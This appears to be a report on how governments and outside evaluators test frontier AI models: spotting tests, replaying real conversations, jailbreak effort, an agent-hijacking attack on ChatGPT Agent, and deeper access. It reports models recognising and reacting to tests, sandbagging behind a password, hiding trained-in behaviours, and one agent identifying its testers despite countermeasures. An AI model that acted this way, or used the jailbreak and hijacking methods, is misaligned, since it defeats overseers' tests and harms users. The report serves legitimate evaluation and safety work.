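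Researchers can also measure whether a model can tell tests from real use by showing it records of conversations and asking which ones come from tests. They score the answers with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 records and nine frontier models. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

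*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 models. Two of the researchers work at AISI. They used 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They chose the best questions for each model separately, because a question that worked well on one model could work badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

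The 2026 scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025 because the records differ. Li and colleagues also found that the models' judgments were influenced by which model had written the replies in a record. Every judging model, regardless of which company made it, rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Some of what looks like test detection may therefore be a reaction to style.

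It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes what models do. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. In several experiments, a model's behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers altered the parts of its internal activity linked to awareness, which is fairly direct evidence of an effect. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

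These findings may be compatible. What a model writes about a test is only a rough guide to what it has recognised, and the effect probably differs between models and tests. The uncertainty is itself a problem for evaluators. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Tests built from real conversations

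If artificial prompts reveal that a model is being tested, one remedy is to use real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI later used on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders count each kind of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

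The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The new models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time across all the kinds studied. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance.

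For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays did better than this assumption in eight.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model needlessly uses its search tool as a calculator. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors arose because the tools in the replay worked slightly differently from those in the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

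A government can make rougher forecasts of this kind without a company's private records. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts for OpenAI's models were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. The factor rose only to 4.0 when the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. The researchers measured these errors using OpenAI's records, so an outside agency without such records could not check how accurate its own forecasts were.

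Replays are of little use for detecting some of the other risks. As OpenAI acknowledges, they capture only problems above a certain frequency, so they too will usually miss a one-in-a-million failure. The study replaced only one reply in each conversation, so it could not measure the effect of months of flattery. It also excluded business customers, users of OpenAI's coding tool and companies that connect their own software to the models, so the remaining conversations would be unlikely to include an attack like the one on Claude Code.

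### What a government test can reproduce

An evaluator can often recreate a problem once somebody has identified it. If long conversations make a model fail 5% of the time, 10,000 long test conversations should produce about 500 failures, enough to study the cause and check a fix. To work out how many users the problem affects, the evaluator also needs to know how common long conversations are, and the developer's records are the best source for that.

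A government team could also reproduce the method behind the spying campaign by giving a model the same false cover story and splitting an attack on a simulated network into harmless-looking jobs. The team could repeat this test on every new model, but it would not learn whether anyone was attacking real targets this way. Finding that out requires searching the developer's logs for patterns across many requests and accounts.

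Evaluators can easily test for sycophancy in single conversations by stating a bad plan or a false belief and counting how often the model agrees. Learning how months of agreement affect someone requires a long study with volunteers, or records that follow the same users over time. Those records contain what people typed, so they provide only indirect evidence of how users' lives changed.

A few requests to Grok were enough to show that the problem persisted. Outsiders could also measure its scale, but only because the images were public. Only the company can count such images when users make them in a private app.

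Problems that arise when agents interact may be the hardest to recreate. An evaluator can put several agents in a simulated office or market, and AISI has replayed an incident from its own testing to see how different models would act. But when agents from several companies interact in real use, each developer normally sees only its own model's side, so a government might need records from all of them to reconstruct what happened.

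## What testing through the public interface can show

A government agency can test a released model as any customer could, by opening an account, sending requests and reading the replies. This is the simplest form of black-box access. It requires no special powers and little money, but the agency has to run the test carefully to get results it can compare from month to month.

### Running a black-box test

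The tester's choice of account and interface affects which product gets tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes stricter refusals for accounts that the company rates as higher risk and for users it believes are under 18. OpenAI also runs a system that looks for signs of the model acting outside its user's instructions. It covers ChatGPT, Codex and one interface for outside software, the Responses API, but not another, the Chat Completions API. A tester who sent every request through the Chat Completions API would learn little about how well that system protects ChatGPT users.

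Next, the tester fixes the model version and the settings, and records them along with the time of each run. The settings include the amount of reasoning, the tools and any system prompt. Mistakes are easy to make even with full access to the model. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the tests.

AISI's first published test, which its *Fourth progress report* (2024) dates to April 2024, covered five models that the public was already using. The models answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology and attempted 105 hacking puzzles, each of which hides a piece of text for the model to find. Experts wrote ten of the puzzles specially, so that the solutions could not have been in any model's training data. The models did about as well on these ten as on the public ones, which suggests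 that they had not simply memorised the answers.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers run each task repeatedly. AISI averaged five runs on the science questions and ten on short software tasks. On the hacking puzzles, it gave each model three attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This method is more lenient than averaging, so the two kinds of score shouldn't be compared directly.

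AISI used another AI model to grade thousands of replies and checked its grades against those of human experts. The grader passed fewer than 1% of the replies that the experts had marked wrong, so it rarely made the worst kind of mistake. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52 between the grader and the experts, compared with 0.8 among the experts themselves.

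The last step is to report the uncertainty. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, most results come from ten runs of each task. AISI first works out the model's success rate on each task, then calculates the standard error of the average from the spread of those rates:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a test has 40 tasks with an average success rate of 50%, and the tasks' true success rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Running each task ten times gives a standard error of about 5.8 points, or a 95% interval of roughly 11 points either side of the average. Running each task 100 times reduces the standard error only to 5.6 points. Running 160 tasks ten times each reduces it to 2.9 points, with 1,600 runs in total instead of 4,000.

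Repeating the same tasks more often can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. A tester who wants to know how good a model is at hacking in general will usually learn more from extra runs on new tasks. Repeats are more useful when the question is whether the model can carry out one particular attack.

### Five public models in 2024

AISI's 2024 test results are now out of date. The best models solved more than half of the hacking puzzles meant for high-school students but struggled with those for university students. Most did about as well on the science questions as experts with PhDs. Two models completed 20 to 40% of software tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and none completed a task that would take a person more than four hours.

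The method used to test safeguards has held up better. AISI asked four of the models openly harmful questions, then asked again using a simple attack. It chose one attack per model, tuned it on a small set of questions and measured it on different ones, so that the score would not depend on the questions used for tuning. Most models seldom complied without an attack, although one answered up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions. When AISI used the attack, every model complied at least once in five tries on almost every question.

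Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported compliance rates of 90 to 100% over five attempts. These rates count a request as successful if the model complied at least once in five attempts, so they don't mean that nine in ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model that complied only 37% of the time would reach 90% on this measure. Counting the best of five is still reasonable, since a real attacker can try again.

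A jailbreak poses little threat if it makes the model produce nonsense. AISI therefore gave the models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in correct answers. The attacks used only standard API requests, so a paying customer could have run them.

### Measuring safeguards in hours

When every model fails almost every time, the failure rate can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. AISI's later work measures how much effort an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. By the time of the Trends Report, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

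The effort varied enormously. The table combines figures from the report with rounder ones from a talk by Xander Davies, who works on AISI's attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) called expert time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
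| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, same kind of request | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the expert broke the earlier model with a jailbreak that was already public but had to invent a new one for the later model. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That reading is generous, because some of the apparent progress could be a difference between companies. AISI didn't name the two models or say whether one company made both, and the third row shows that companies differed about tenfold at the same time.

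AISI found one model about 30 times harder to jailbreak on biological requests than on others, so an overall "time to jailbreak" means very little unless the tester names the kind of request. AISI also found harmful requests that some models answered without a jailbreak, so an ordinary user could get harmful answers by accident.

Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in classifiers and in training against attacks, not to models becoming more capable. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The time an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. The experts also improve with practice, so an attack that took them seven hours in 2025 may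 indicate a stronger defence than a seven-hour attack would have in 2023.

For the Trends Report, AISI had API access to the models, sometimes before release or with safeguards that differed from the public version's. The report does not mark which results came from which version, so its charts can't show how well a product on sale at a given time was defended.

Later figures use different measures. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes an expert's hours a less natural unit. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimated what an attacker would have to pay. FAR.AI, a research organisation outside government, attacked four models under identical conditions, seeking reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost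 less than $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood this set of attacks, though they may still be vulnerable to others.

In recent tests of GPT-6 Astra, one of the best-defended products, four private firms attacked the safeguards with more information than the public has, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and then added protections against them. Safeguards have clearly improved since 2024, but unevenly across products, and an attacker can choose the product with the weakest ones.

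### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

AISI mostly tested whether a user could get harmful help from a model, while CAISI tested whether an attacker could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, carries out tasks on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it has a visual browser and a terminal for running code, and it can connect to services such as Google Drive. Users can also log in to websites through it, so an attacker could benefit from stealing that access.

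OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (12 September 2025) describes a test of a released AI agent. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then later attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

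At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. Its team, which included specialists in computer security and AI agents, then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

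CAISI most likely found the flaws in the last two weeks of July, though OpenAI didn't give the date. OpenAI placed the joint work in that month and said the attacks on the released system came after the early access. AISI's work on the same product is harder to classify as before or after the launch, because AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI had prototypes and internal information that no customer could get, so its results are better evidence about deeper access than about the public interface.

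OpenAI had tested the product before launch. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. But those researchers were testing mainly whether it would give dangerous biological help. CAISI's finding depended on searching for ordinary software flaws and AI weaknesses together, with all the product's parts connected.

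OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts behind the success rate, so the rate's precision is unknown. Five successes in ten attempts, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%. This uncertainty hardly mattered for the decision to fix the flaws, because an attack that works half the time would succeed against at least one of two independent targets 75% of the time.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed the collaboration on 25 September and said CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements. It gave no figures of its own, so the success rate and the speed of the repair come from OpenAI's account. The case is strong evidence that testing a finished product can uncover flaws that earlier tests missed, but weaker evidence of what a complete outsider could do, because early access had given CAISI an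 advantage.

### What the safeguards hide

Testing the public product is a good way to measure how often its safeguards allow harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones. The nonprofit SecureBio measured both for GPT-6 Astra, using a version with its safeguards on. OpenAI reported that the product refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, which means it blocked nearly five times as many as the older model. Biologists would notice that increase, but a test of harmful requests alone would miss it.

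Many of the scores that developers publish come from testing a model without the safeguards around it, such as classifiers. OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful conversations this way to check that the model behaves well by itself, and tests the whole system against attacks in separate exercises. An outside test of the released product adds an independent check on the model and its safeguards together, as the public uses them.

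Tests through the public interface can understate what the model could do without the same safeguards. In one set of tasks, Astra had to use a software flaw to build a working demonstration of an attack. It completed 2.4% of the tasks with the usual safeguards, which apply to ordinary accounts, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals.

The most direct remedy is to ask the developer for a version with reduced or no safeguards. If the developer says no, the tester can at least count refusals separately from failed attempts and try harmless tasks that need the same skill. A successful jailbreak also lets the tester see some of the ability that the safeguards hide.

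Better tools also improve a model's performance, and an evaluator can build many of them around a public API. In one of AISI's experiments, two weeks of work on a model's prompts and tools raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. AISI acknowledges that it may still underestimate the models' best performance, partly because it often can't retrain them, even through the developers' retraining services.

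### Limits on the number of runs

Developers limit how many requests an account can send. If the limit were 100 an hour, ten runs of 600 questions would take two and a half days, which is manageable. The three million conversations needed to catch a one-in-a-million failure would take about 1,250 days, by which time the model would no longer be available.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, a standard AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. No agency will match that through a customer account. An agency can negotiate a higher usage limit, or it can stay within the existing one by running more tasks with fewer repeats and adding runs only where the result is still uncertain.

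### Changes during the test

A test that lasts three weeks may begin on one version of a product and end on another. If the developer offers dated versions through its API, the tester should use one, though the classifiers around the model can still change. If an app has no dated versions, the tester can repeat a fixed set of control questions every day and run the main tasks in random order, so that a change halfway through does not affect the results for only one subject.

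Control questions can reliably detect only large changes in a model. With 200 questions and a score of around 80%, chance alone could move the result by up to about eight points between two days. A bigger drop would be a reason to stop and ask the developer what had changed. A smaller change could easily go unnoticed, so it is safer to test over a short period, and the report should give the test dates.

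### Permission and disguise

An evaluator who repeatedly asks a model for help with attacks looks much like an attacker. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit malicious activity, and the company may restrict or ban an account that keeps making such requests. It can also move the account to stricter safeguards, which changes the product being tested. Towards the end of AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI had turned off bans for AISI's testers, so they could continue.

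Testers usually get written permission from the developer, with a promise not to ban their accounts. AISI and CAISI can get this through their voluntary agreements with several developers. But banning attackers is a safeguard too, and a test with bans switched off doesn't measure its effect. To measure it, testers can also run some attacks on accounts with normal enforcement and record how many requests each account makes before it is restricted or banned.

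Permission creates another problem because the developer then knows who is testing. The developer could apply stronger safeguards to those accounts than to others, or add the test questions to its training data. An AI agent may also work out who is testing it without the developer's help. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite measures to prevent this.

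An agency can check for special treatment by running the same tasks, with questions the developer hasn't seen, from declared accounts and from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. If the declared accounts get noticeably safer answers, the agency has reason to distrust those answers. The undeclared accounts may break the terms of use, so the agency should get the developer's consent in advance without revealing which accounts they are.

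## What deeper access to a model adds

An agency can ask a cooperating developer for much more than a promise not to ban its testers' accounts. The developer can switch off the model's safeguards, reveal what happens inside the model, let the agency retrain it, or share documents about its training and testing. Each kind of access lets the agency measure something it can't measure through the public product, but also increases the damage that a leak or a dishonest tester could do.

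### Removing the safeguards

The smallest step beyond the public product is to turn off the classifiers, which lets a tester see which harmful requests the model itself refuses. The next step is a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. It attempts almost any task, so a failure is much more likely to mean that it lacks the skill. Safeguards can hide most of what a model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on attack tasks showed.

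Removing one layer at a time also shows how much each layer contributes. Suppose the model alone would answer 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the classifiers alone would miss 50. If the two layers fail independently, about five requests would get through both. If they tend to fail on the same requests, as many as 50 could get through. A tester with only the public product can count the requests that get through, but can't tell how many more would if an attacker found a way around the classifiers.

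Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary of it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the full text can help a tester tell whether a model tried and failed or held back. It can also contain plans that never appear in the answer. But the reasoning may leave out things that affect the model's behaviour, so finding no problems in it is only weak evidence that there are none.

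Charnock and colleagues still count all of this as black-box access, so an agency could test a version with no safeguards and accurately report that it had black-box access.

### Word probabilities and internal activity

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability before the software picks one. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 70%. A tester who sees only the answers must estimate this from repeated runs, and ten runs would give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. With access to the probabilities, the tester could read the 70% directly from a single run.

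For a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probability of each token, given the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Access to a model's output probabilities can reveal rare behaviour. If a model starts a harmful answer with a particular phrase once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can instead supply the phrase and calculate how likely the model is to write it. The result covers only that wording, and the model could phrase the same harmful answer in many other ways. Models that reason before answering are harder to measure because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning, so the tester still needs several runs.

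Going deeper, a tester can look at activations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. One way to read them is with a probe, a small program that uses the activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and researchers fit the numbers w and b to examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive. A high score suggests a lie. Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs, as they did in the experiments that altered models' awareness of being tested.

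### Retraining the model

An evaluator who is allowed to retrain a model can train it further on chosen examples. This is especially useful if the model might be sandbagging, or hiding its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding a skill, on some tests. These two did badly unless the prompt contained a password, which made it possible to check that they had the skill. The red team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

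The blue team began with 160 person-hours, during which it was not allowed to retrain the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The probes detected one sandbagger, but the odd habits triggered them too. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could retrain the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but its final classifications were still right for only two of the five models.

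Retraining was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to an agency that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it needs the model's highest score, whatever the reason for the earlier low one.

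Training the sandbaggers to stop refusing requests did not restore their performance, so a helpful-only version of a model might still perform below its ability. Training them on examples from tests where they weren't sandbagging also failed. The contest involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so it can't show how often these methods work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

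### Documents and access to staff

Some of the most useful access is information about the model rather than the ability to run it. Charnock and colleagues divide the information a developer can share into four groups: training data, the settings of the released product, the company's own tests, and its safeguards. Evaluators who know which subjects the training data covered can guess which dangerous skills to look for, and knowing how a filter works lets them aim attacks at its weak points.

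Companies can share very different amounts of each kind of information. A company might only confirm that the results of its own tests don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI did for METR. It could go further and describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Transcripts let an evaluator check whether a low score came from a weak model or a bad test.

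METR received evidence that the public can't see when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the dangers of AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among the material METR could use. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence.

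Documents matter even more when the question is about the company's conduct. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model might work against it:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
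- The company would notice reasoning aimed at subversion.

Testing the finished model mainly helps check the claim about test results. To check the other claims, an evaluator needs training records, logs of the company's own use of the model, and a way to test the company's monitoring. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

In September 2026, leading companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight.

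### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining model access, information and time. They intend the levels to match the EU code of practice's standards for "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Minimal: the system prompt, subjects excluded from the training data | At least 20 business days |
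| AL2 | Grey-box: adds word probabilities, classifier responses and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Substantial: adds detailed product settings and the methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: adds full access to activations and control over how retraining works | Comprehensive: adds the contents of datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

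Even AL1 is demanding. AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, far less time than AL1 requires, whichever version it had. After a release, an agency can easily spend 20 days on a test, but a customer account doesn't give it a version without safeguards or the company's test results.

Information and time matter as much as model access because each limits how much an evaluator can do with the others. An evaluator with three days can't do much with a thousand pages of test reports. Seeing the model's word probabilities can partly make up for a short test, since they give a precise result from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can generally replace another. One of their examples is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209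 billion possibilities. Extra weeks of asking the model questions would hardly help an evaluator find the backdoor, but examining the model's internals might.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AL2 was already feasible for frontier companies, but that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. This may be starting to change. According to Mowshowitz, one of the four assessors OpenAI signed up in November was Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internals.

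A reader can't tell from the labels alone exactly what access an evaluator had, so a plain list of that access would be more useful than a level. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts a model's full written reasoning in AL2. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), call on evaluators working inside companies to be open about the access they had.

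### When deeper access changes the findings

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked teams to find an objective that the researchers had planted in a model. The teams with the model's weights and training data found it, and the team with only an interface did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this result in support of deeper access. The result is good evidence that access can decide the outcome of an audit. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

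A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to white-box methods. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and was trained further not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

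With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many openings, which the model under test then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool needed no access to the model's internals. The white-box tools all did worse than the best black-box ones, though for one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

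Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence from a tool often did not lead to a correct guess. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to work out what the evidence meant. The results depend partly on the investigator's skill, so a stronger agent or a human expert might learn more from the same activations. The white-box tools also didn't let the agent search the training data, and access to that data may help explain why the 2025 teams did so well.

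The winning tool also required removing the chat format and having the model continue raw text. Chat apps don't let users do this, so an agency testing a closed model would probably need the developer to provide a special interface. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

### Access, data and computing power

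Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor could make up for limited access to a model with more queries or more computing power. They trained probes for three audit tasks and varied access, queries and computing power together, running each combination 64 times.

The lowest level of access included only the model's answer. Higher levels added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power meant the size of the probe, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers across the tasks.

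Two tasks used small models that give yes-or-no predictions. In one, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. In the other, it had to detect when a developer had secretly returned the model's response to a different input. The third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to detect whether a reply was a lie.

The table shows the main effects. For the gap between groups, a larger fall in error is better. The other two tasks use AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

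| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between groups (1,650 small models) | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect swapped responses (1,500 small models) | AUROC rose by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
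| Detect lies (4 language models) | AUROC rose by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rose by at most 0.035 |

A gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it from the answers alone, and asking more questions makes the estimate more precise. With swapped responses, each answer looks plausible by itself, so an auditor who saw only the answers stayed at an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, however many queries or however large a probe they used.

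Lie detection was in between. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. More data could therefore replace most of the benefit of access to a hidden layer, and all of it for one of the four models, Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could bargain over all three resources. For instance, a company that won't reveal a model's internals might offer a much higher limit on queries. This seems to contradict Charnock and colleagues mostly because the two groups have different problems in mind. More queries are a good substitute for access to internals when the model's answers contain the evidence but are noisy, and a poor one when the answers contain almost no evidence, as with a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

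The study's numbers are a weak guide to how much computing power an agency needs to find out what a frontier model can do. The small models had five inputs and three hidden layers, the largest with only 32 units. Computing power also meant something different in the study than in AISI's hacking tests, where a larger budget gives the tested model more tokens to work with.

The lie detectors were also less accurate on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their training data came from cases in which the model was instructed to deceive. With the most data and access, they had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on others. In one setting, where a model changed its answer because the situation involved possible harm, they did no better than chance. More training examples often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes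 learned details specific to the original kind. A government that relied on such a probe could get a very good score in validation and still miss the deception it was worried about.

### AISI's work with OpenAI across two releases

AISI's attacks on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse are an example of deep access that continued after launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, a period that included two product launches.

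AISI had helpful-only versions of the models, prototypes of the safeguards, and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, which showed why they had let an attack through. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and built special configurations in response to AISI's findings.

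AISI repeatedly looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It also used AISI's jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

Tests of the whole product were especially useful. AISI found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these errors, because they were in the connections between the product's parts.

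According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. OpenAI did not publish success rates for the attacks before and after the fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger. It also didn't say which vulnerabilities AISI found after each launch. The case supports the idea that repeated testing leads to fixes more than the idea that testing after release finds vulnerabilities that earlier tests miss.

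Unlike a single test before launch, working this way meant that AISI already understood the safeguards when the products came out, so it didn't have to start again with each release. But OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for a criminal without AISI's access to discover. A vulnerability report from such a test shows that a weakness exists, but judging how easily an outsider could exploit it requires a separate test through an ordinary account.

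### The risks of giving access

Developers have reason to be cautious, because someone could steal the weights and have a copy of the model that the company could neither monitor nor withdraw. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

An evaluator can also leak secrets without holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A list of successful jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and such a model can cause harm even when the tester is honest, as a British cyber test showed in July 2026.

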